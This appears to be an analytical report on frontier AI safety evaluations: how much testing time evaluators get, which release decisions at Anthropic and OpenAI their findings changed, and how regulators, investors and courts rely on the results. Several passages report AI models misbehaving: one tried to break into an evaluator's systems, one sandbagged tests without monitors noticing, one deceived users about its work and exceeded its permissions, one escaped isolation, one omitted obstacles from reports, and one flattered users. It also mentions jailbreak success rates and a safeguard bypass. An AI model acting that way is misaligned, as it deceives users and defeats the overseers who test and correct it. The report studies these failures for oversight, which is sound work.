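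A short test can also miss cheating. The Decoder reported in 2026 that every model in a set of AISI's hacking evaluations broke the rules at times. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible, a model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Evaluators who don't catch such behavior may credit a model with skills it didn't use, or overlook more worrying ones. Extra days would help because someone has to read the transcripts.

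### What an extra month would relieve

Evaluators can run short of calendar time, staff and computation, or valid tests. An extra month before release directly relieves only the first of these shortages. It gives evaluators time to run trials with human participants, let single attempts run for days, and find and fix errors. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer access lets outside evaluators design tests for a particular model, then adapt and rerun them. They acknowledge that longer access also takes up developers' staff time and can interfere with release schedules.

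METR made a similar judgment about its three weeks of work on o3 and o4-mini. In a statement quoted by Architecture & Governance, it said more thorough evaluations were "likely to reveal additional capabilities or risk-relevant observations." This was an informed prediction, but METR had not measured what it missed.

Money can relieve a shortage of staff or computation without moving the release date. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it sometimes delays or skips measuring public models because its capacity is limited. Testing for four weeks instead of one, at the same daily spending, would let evaluators use four times as many tokens. If AISI's pattern held, that would bring two doublings' worth of improvement. Raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million would bring more than four doublings' worth, and a large AI company could pay for that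 within the original week by running many attempts at once.

Extra time helps least when valid tests are in short supply. Evaluators learn nothing more by spending another month on a benchmark that a model has already saturated. Cisco had to build its own benchmark for its security models, and its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that "there is a crisis in benchmarking." Evaluators might be able to write harder tests in a month, but only if the company has people free to do it.

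Sometimes the right test is missing. Adler's *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* discusses a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their delusions. OpenAI hadn't run the right tests for this behavior, so spending more days on its existing tests would probably not have exposed it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends more emphasis on earlier testing and better forecasts of what models will be able to do, instead of more testing just before release.

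No published study appears to have given comparable teams different numbers of days to test the same model and compared what they found. Anthropic's virus trials with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed in length, but the model changed too. That shorter testing misses dangers is therefore an inference. It is strongest where a deadline cuts short a human trial or prevents evaluators from building a better scaffold, and weakest where they would have spent the extra days rerunning tests that no longer work.

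## Release decisions that evaluators' findings did or did not change

Better testing protects the public only if executives act on the results. Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each delayed or restricted models after in-house tests, and OpenAI has abandoned a model it was about to launch. But OpenAI has also released an update despite some testers' doubts, and former staff have described launches that bypassed a safety board.

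### Bioweapons tests at Anthropic

Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days after five members of its frontier red team couldn't tell whether the model was safe. They were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, in February 2025 when they received results from a controlled trial suggesting that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the data for hours at their hotel but remained unsure. TIME reported this about a year later, and the news site Hvylya summarized the account.

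An earlier report, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025), seems to describe the same episode. According to the report, senior members of the safety team messaged Dario Amodei, the chief executive, in mid-February, when the model was days from release and Anthropic was hurrying to keep up with competitors. They worried that without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create bioweapons.

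The two accounts agree on the month, the model and the danger, and Bloomberg's appeared within three months of the events. Both probably depend on what people at Anthropic told reporters. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth describes spending three days at the company's headquarters and interviewing nearly a dozen executives and researchers. A company that grants this kind of access can expect some flattering stories, but this one also shows how close Anthropic came to releasing a model its own experts were unsure about.

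Anthropic's team already had a worrying result and needed to work out what it meant, which is a smaller job than searching for an unknown danger. In the earlier illustration, ten more days of searching would uncover a dangerous ability only about 15% of the time. Anthropic released the model on February 24 without moving it to a higher level of safeguards. Either the extra work had reassured the evaluators, or executives accepted the remaining doubt.

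Hacker News user lebovic, who claims to have taken part in the trial, wrote that a participant without expertise "got huge uplift from the model". This is weak evidence because it is a forum comment about a single participant, who may have been unusually able.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently three months later. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that Claude Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic had pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had measures to contain such risks, and TIME called Opus 4 the first real test of that policy.

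Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 because it could no longer rule out, as clearly as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed the threshold for that level. It had not established that Opus 4 did cross it. The release included stronger filters against requests for help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day under Level 2.

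The evaluators' finding changed the terms of the release, but there is no sign that it changed the date. Anthropic added safeguards that it could have skipped if the result had been more favorable, so the evaluation did more than justify a decision already made. A critic could still say that the safeguards made a risky release look acceptable, and could point to the eleven-month gap that Anthropic later found in its filters.

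### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o although some of its testers were uneasy. The new version flattered ChatGPT's users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

The model's flattery was a problem of behavior rather than a dangerous capability, so no threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied. In an account published on May 2, OpenAI said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

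The episode shows how executives can overrule an objection when nobody has built a test to support it. But the testers hadn't clearly identified the danger, and executives can't cancel a launch every time someone feels uneasy. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly.

OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model ran on its own computers. It was more cautious that summer with a model that people would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes a post in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed time for more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote. Altman announced the delay about a week before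 the planned launch. OpenAI released the model in August and reported that even versions it had trained for biology and hacking stayed below its High threshold.

### How Astra reached the Critical level

The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI published dated accounts as it went along. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. The conclusion was based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days.

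Before it had proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model. OpenAI estimated that monitoring across its research systems takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. On this evidence, a few days of testing were enough to change how the company worked.

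OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack widely used, well-protected software. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox, although the experts later found that the browser it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

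If the experts had stopped each test after a day, they would have found the operating system attack but missed the one on the browser. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The outside firm Irregular reported less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The in-house and outside results may differ because the evaluators chose different targets or ran Astra for different lengths of time. Either way, the in-house experts reported a more serious danger than the outsiders did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that employees merely reassure.

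#### The training pause

OpenAI's two-week training pause is weaker evidence of the evaluators' influence. In a post on August 18, OpenAI linked the pause to Astra's early results and the Hugging Face break-in. In another on September 1, it said it had paused the training after the break-in to make its systems more secure. Neither post gives a start date, so readers can't tell whether the pause began before the evaluators reported their doubts.

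Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the company had now paused part of its development over safety for the first time. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Outsiders can say only that the evaluations and the break-in both gave OpenAI reason to be more cautious.

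OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28. By then, OpenAI had raised its security requirements but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

#### Release and unresolved doubts

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after its first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days." OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to let more defenders use them later.

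The case for releasing Astra depended on safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve got past the model itself, though there were other filters behind it. OpenAI also tempted both models to attack the systems around a test instead of completing it. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

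OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When told to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, said the system card described a dangerously powerful model that researchers couldn't understand or confidently control. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* later reported.

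Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model did part of its reasoning in a form other than ordinary language, which alarmed outside safety experts because companies read a model's reasoning to catch bad behavior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of this method and that the coverage had caused undue alarm.

OpenAI released Astra despite these doubts, arguing that it behaved better overall than the model it replaced. Its evaluators had evidence for that. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a model can hide bad behavior from its monitors, a drop in flags is weaker evidence that it behaves better.

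The Critical rating attracted most of the attention, but OpenAI also had to rate Astra's danger in biology. It kept the model at High because Astra scored below the Critical thresholds on four tests of biological design. Three of those tests were new, and OpenAI called their thresholds preliminary. It had set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Thresholds that the company expects to revise are weak grounds for ruling out a Critical rating, although Astra missed most of them by a wide margin.

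### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of it, called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

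GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. Internal tests also showed that it was less consistently honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said developers want a model to keep going when a task gets difficult, but that persistence may also lead it past limits it should respect. GPT-6.1 had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness but worse at respecting those limits.

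The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often introduced new products. But abandoning a whole generation of models would have cost more. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* noted that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deceptive behavior and train those later versions to behave better. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that OpenAI had added two more models the week before and that a spokesperson said others would follow soon.

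OpenAI was also under unusual political pressure. It had recently disclosed that its agents had targeted government websites, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. A company in that position benefits from showing restraint. The test results could still be accurate, but it is harder to know whether they would have stopped a launch without that pressure.

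This decision was separate from an incident on September 20, when a research model in training used a network flaw to reach a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep the model offline. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then temporarily halted training and evaluations of its most powerful models. According to Mint, OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1.

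In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported in its test summary that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That sounds close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, though it may have been milder this time, or other improvements may have outweighed it. OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark that would let outsiders check whether it applied the same standard to both releases.

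### Launches that bypassed a safety board

OpenAI acted on its evaluators' finding about GPT-6.1. Other disputes at OpenAI concern launches that went ahead before the required review. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve models before public release. In 2022, Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had evaluated it.

Microsoft disputed this when The New York Times first reported it in June 2024, then acknowledged that it had run a small test without the joint safety board's prior review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board of directors about the test. It also says he told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned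 that it had approved only one.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the India test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Courthouse News reported that Campbell considered the launch a sign that OpenAI wasn't following its safety processes. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

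In a video deposition for the same case, Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, Futurism's *Under Oath* reported.

This evidence is better than most of the anonymous complaints about short testing windows, because Murati and Campbell spoke under oath and by name, and Microsoft admitted the main fact about India. Still, lawyers chose the questions, and Musk's side wanted to show that OpenAI had neglected its mission. The evidence also concerns a different failure, since the board had not yet had a chance to give a warning about the model in India that anyone could overrule.

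### Comparing the decisions

| Model and date | What testers found | Time available | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | No prior board review | None for the board | Microsoft ran the test | Used in India |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Possible help with bioweapons | Warning days before launch, then ten more days | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under company policy | Delayed |
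| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Behavior "felt" off to some testers | Not reported | OpenAI; no individual named | Released, withdrawal began within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Bioweapons threshold not ruled out | Not reported | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under company policy | Released with stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, summer 2025 | More tests needed | Several extra weeks | Altman announced the delay | Delayed, then released |
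| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical hacking ability | Days before first warning, four weeks more before launch | OpenAI; no individual named in its announcements | Delayed and restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding permission | Not reported | OpenAI; Jain explained the decision | Not released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | More omissions when reporting its work | Not reported | OpenAI; no individual named | Released |

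The delays show that evaluators can affect a release. For Astra, dated events link test results to new security rules and a later launch. But the table doesn't give the testing window for half the models, so the cases can't show whether evaluators with more time have more influence.

#### Capabilities and behavior

The tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra concerned dangerous capabilities, and all three models reached customers. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 because of its behavior. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a company's framework lets it release a model with a dangerous ability once it believes its safeguards are good enough, while dishonesty is hard to fix by adding a filter.

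An assistant that lies about its work or uses tools without permission is also harder to sell, so in September OpenAI's safety and sales staff had some of the same reasons to worry. A model that could help a terrorist may still be pleasant for everyone else to use, so holding one back is a better test of whether evaluators can prevail against commercial pressure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest example, though the delay lasted only ten days.

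Users in OpenAI's trials liked the faulty, flattering version of GPT-4o. Commercial measurements can favor bad behavior until the harm becomes obvious, when it is too late to prevent the launch and the company has to reverse it.

#### Which decisions become public

Companies have more reason to publicize a delay than an objection they overruled. OpenAI gave Axios the news about Astra first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Jain gave an interview about GPT-6.1. By contrast, the public learned about the skipped review in India from former employees, and about most disputes over short testing windows from anonymous sources.

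Outsiders may overestimate how often executives listen to evaluators if delays become public more often than overruled objections. Suppose that evaluators raise 20 serious objections, and executives delay releases over ten and overrule the other ten. If nine of the delays become public but only one of the overruled objections does, outsiders will think executives listen 90% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

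Some delays also stay private for a while. The public seems to have learned of the hold on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from reporters, not a company announcement, and there may be other delays that nobody has disclosed. The public record is probably still biased in the companies' favor, because they can announce a delay whenever it suits them.

A company can also pause training partly for publicity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might see a pause as responsible management or as a sign of trouble, so it isn't obvious which company gained. The two companies' responses do show that similar concerns can lead executives to different decisions.

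#### What one delay says about the next release

A delay shows that a company acted on its evaluators' findings once, but not that it tested its other models enough or would do the same when it had more to lose. OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 while it had a similar model on sale. It had much less freedom with GPT-4o in 2024, when its leaders insisted on launching the day before a rival's conference and the only fallback was an older version of the model.

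People outside the companies have also stopped or delayed models when in-house evaluators had not. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable. The government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models four days after Fable's launch, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

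Outside evaluators can also miss things. Irregular's tests alone might not have persuaded OpenAI that Astra was Critical. In-house experts had the computing power to let the model work on one target for more than a day, and OpenAI acted on what they found. A month earlier, OpenAI had taken about a week to discover that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). It later deactivated one of the models involved, which it had never released. In that case, testing just before release would have come too late, as Hobbhahn argued.

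## Who relies on evaluation results, and whether they persuade

Executives can question their evaluators before a release, while regulators, buyers and investors mostly see what the company chooses to publish. The claim that in-house evaluators lend credibility to rushed releases is true only if at least one of these audiences has mistaken a weak result for a strong one. People who cite a company's tests are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the tests changed what they did, because people also cite evidence for decisions they have already made.

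### A red team with a public role

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had an explicit mandate to publicize its findings, according to Goldman (2025) in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*. Its roughly 15 researchers ran thousands of tests in areas such as biology and hacking. The team belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, while Anthropic's other safety teams reported to its technical leaders. Similar teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were placed closer to research and security.

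The team had started its own blog in August 2025. That month one of its members, Keane Lucas, told the DEF CON hacking convention that Claude had beaten many human competitors in hacking contests. He also described its failures, which included faking the secret codes that contestants have to steal. The team's assessments had led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, so its researchers were both supplying evidence for release decisions and representing the company in public.

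Outside experts told Goldman that this was good for business. Wendy Anderson, a defense technology executive who used to work at the Department of Defense, said that companies with safety at the core of their strategy earn credibility with regulators and help shape the rules that determine who gets the most valuable government work. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, thought the team's place in the policy division probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy." These are informed opinions, but neither expert pointed to a contract Anthropic had won, or a rule it had shaped, because of a test result.

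Clark called the team's position in the company "a very intentional decision." He said that the main motive was safety and the purpose was to give everyone better information about the risks of AI, but that Anthropic also expected this to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems than exists today." A company can honestly believe that good tests will help it sell more, but it matters more whether the team would publicize a finding that hurt sales as readily as one that made Claude look impressive.

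Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, worked together to test whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information. They found that it did not, and later built a tool that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The agency took part in the testing and brought its own expertise, so it did not rely solely on the findings of an in-house team.

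Anthropic's reputation for safety also offered it limited protection. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

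The dispute was about how the government could use Claude, not whether Anthropic had tested it properly, so it doesn't show that officials distrusted the evaluators. It suggests that trust built through safety work matters little when a customer wants something the company won't provide. Officials also didn't treat Anthropic's tests as settling whether its models were safe, since they forced the company to withdraw its most powerful ones in June.

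Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Goldman that the test of Anthropic's seriousness would be whether it put national security concerns raised by its own policy team ahead of its business interests. The company has now shown that it will give up government business over a principle, which is different from doing so because evaluators found something alarming.

The red team's work doesn't seem to have changed the minds of people who already had firm views about AI risk. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using safety fears to win rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called the accusation "an outrageous lie." The nonprofit SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute criticized leading companies, including Anthropic, for managing risk badly.

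#### Where the team is now

Anthropic has since moved the Frontier Red Team into the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads as head of public benefit. The institute also includes teams that study how people use AI and how it affects jobs. A separate public policy team under Sarah Heck handles the company's positions on issues like export controls and energy.

The change partly separates the testers from the lobbyists, but the team has kept its public role. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes its work as producing "useful evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy, and industry." *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the team's leader, Logan Graham, called for safety standards across the industry, warning that models could hack systems and blackmail users.

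Graham was asking for rules that would bind Anthropic too, which counts against the view that the team exists to make Anthropic's releases look safe. Huang might reply that such rules would cost smaller rivals more. Even so, Graham was using the team's findings to argue that voluntary testing wasn't enough, which is nearly the opposite of using them to legitimize releases.

### What the law accepts

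Lawmakers have mostly accepted developers' own evaluations as evidence and focused on making companies report them. California's SB 53 requires developers to summarize their results and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could therefore break the law by exaggerating a test, but probably not by candidly reporting a weak one. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on safety plans that developers write themselves.

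The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to try to make them misbehave. The developers can do this work themselves. The clearest guidance on how long it should take is the 20 business days given in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. A company that spends less time has to explain why to the EU AI Office, but the 20 days are not a mandatory waiting period for every model.

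No law required outside evaluation when NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) examined the question in the fall. The AI Act only recommends it. Several outside evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum working conditions and says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

SecureBio, the biosecurity group, used that standard when it tested GPT-6 Astra. It had agreed with OpenAI on five business days and narrowed its assessment to fit, but it got only four, a fifth of the time the standard suggests. SecureBio didn't gain any time by using the standard, but it did publish the shortfall as a result, so readers of the disclosure can discount the result of the test. In-house teams publish nothing equivalent about their own working conditions.

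Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power and argued for laws that set how extensive outside evaluations must be. Such a law would also help in-house evaluators, because an executive who wanted to launch early could no longer treat the testing schedule as the company's decision alone.

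Companies also use their evaluations to show that they have kept promises to governments. On its *Voluntary Commitments* page, Anthropic lists its regular evaluations among the measures that fulfill pledges such as those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic made the pledges, ran the tests and judged them sufficient. The page is good evidence that the company uses its evaluators' work to reassure governments, but it doesn't show whether any government asked further questions, or would have asked them without the evaluations.

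The US government's standards are even harder to assess. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August 2026 to clear up confusion about how Washington would handle frontier models, but that the administration kept its rulebook private. A month later, a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing such models, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how much weight officials give to a developer's tests.

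### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Internal controls first monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in biology and hacking. An internal team then checks that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

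The whole arrangement therefore depends on in-house evaluation. The upper layers mostly check whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", in the accord's words. Power's complaint about audits could apply here, since a company could run its process well but use a test that is too short. The four commitments include no minimum testing time and no result that would oblige a company to stop a release.

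The accord also has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-regulation." The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense.

The companies in the White House AI accord were open about wanting to reassure people. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes each company responsible for developing its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended.

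This is probably the clearest public example of companies offering internal testing to a government that could have sought binding rules instead. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the US would stick to self-regulation. But Trump had resisted new AI rules before the meeting, so he may have just used the companies' promises to defend a position he already held. Better evidence that such promises persuade would be a legislator who had supported a bill, then dropped it and cited the accord as the reason.

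Some of the intended audience was not reassured. Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks of AI, and Democrats in Congress kept asking for stronger protections.

#### How independent the outside layer is

The accord's external auditors could make up for some weaknesses of in-house testing, but only if they are free to criticize. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

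METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator with such incentives can still do honest work, as METR did when it disputed Anthropic's account of its own progress. But readers who assume that external evaluators are disinterested could overlook these incentives, just as readers of in-house evaluations can forget that the company employs the evaluators.

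### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus it made public on October 26, 2026, Anthropic mostly emphasized what its safety tests can't do, even though a company that wants to sell shares has an obvious reason to boast about them.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". The company added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline because they keep getting better at hiding their objectives.

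In a draft that Reuters reviewed a month earlier, Anthropic also called evaluation awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). That is blunter than anything in the opening summary of the Opus 4.6 system card.

Anthropic also warned investors that, with AI now contributing to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* interpreted this to mean that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly.

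Much of this is standard legal caution. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so they list every risk they can think of, and Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Still, Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 in its own filing. The details matter more than the length, since a standard warning wouldn't normally include a model's awareness that it is being tested.

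The legal threat may explain why investors got such plain caveats. A company has more to lose from an overconfident sentence in a prospectus than from one in a system card, although SB 53 has narrowed the difference. If so, how candidly a company describes its tests depends on the penalty for misleading people, perhaps more than on the evaluators' honesty.

#### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic did make a commercial case for safety elsewhere in the document, writing that building reliable and trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility "and that the market will reward it." But it also called the returns on its safety spending unclear. Wang and Soni cited company figures in which safety took up roughly 6% of its research computing during one week that July.

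Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors its revenue depends on launching new models, and that it can't stay among the leading developers without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Evaluators have to fit their work into that schedule. The statement doesn't show that executives cut a particular test short, but it confirms that delays are expensive, and it comes from the company rather than an anonymous employee.

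Critics disagreed about whether Anthropic had been too alarming or not alarming enough. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety." In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* noted that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust its leadership while warning of disaster from its products.

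None of this shows whether the evaluations persuaded anyone to invest. Estimates of Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion, but its revenue had risen by 1,300% in a year, which would attract investors whatever they thought of its biology tests. Researchers could learn more by asking large funds what they read before buying, or by tracking how a listed AI company's share price changes after it publishes a bad evaluation.

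### Rushed tests as evidence in court

Plaintiffs can also use a company's evaluations against it. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They accused OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. That November, the plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits made a similar accusation. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death.

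The complaint contains accusations rather than findings, and it drew on published reports about the GPT-4o launch, so it doesn't independently confirm those reports. It is evidence that a week of testing that might have reassured the public in 2024 had become a liability a year later.

The Raines would also have to connect the hurried tests to the harm. OpenAI's Preparedness tests at the time covered weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomy, and another month of them might have shown nothing about how the chatbot would treat a distressed teenager over hundreds of conversations. A stronger argument might be that OpenAI should have run a different kind of test but was too rushed to think of it.

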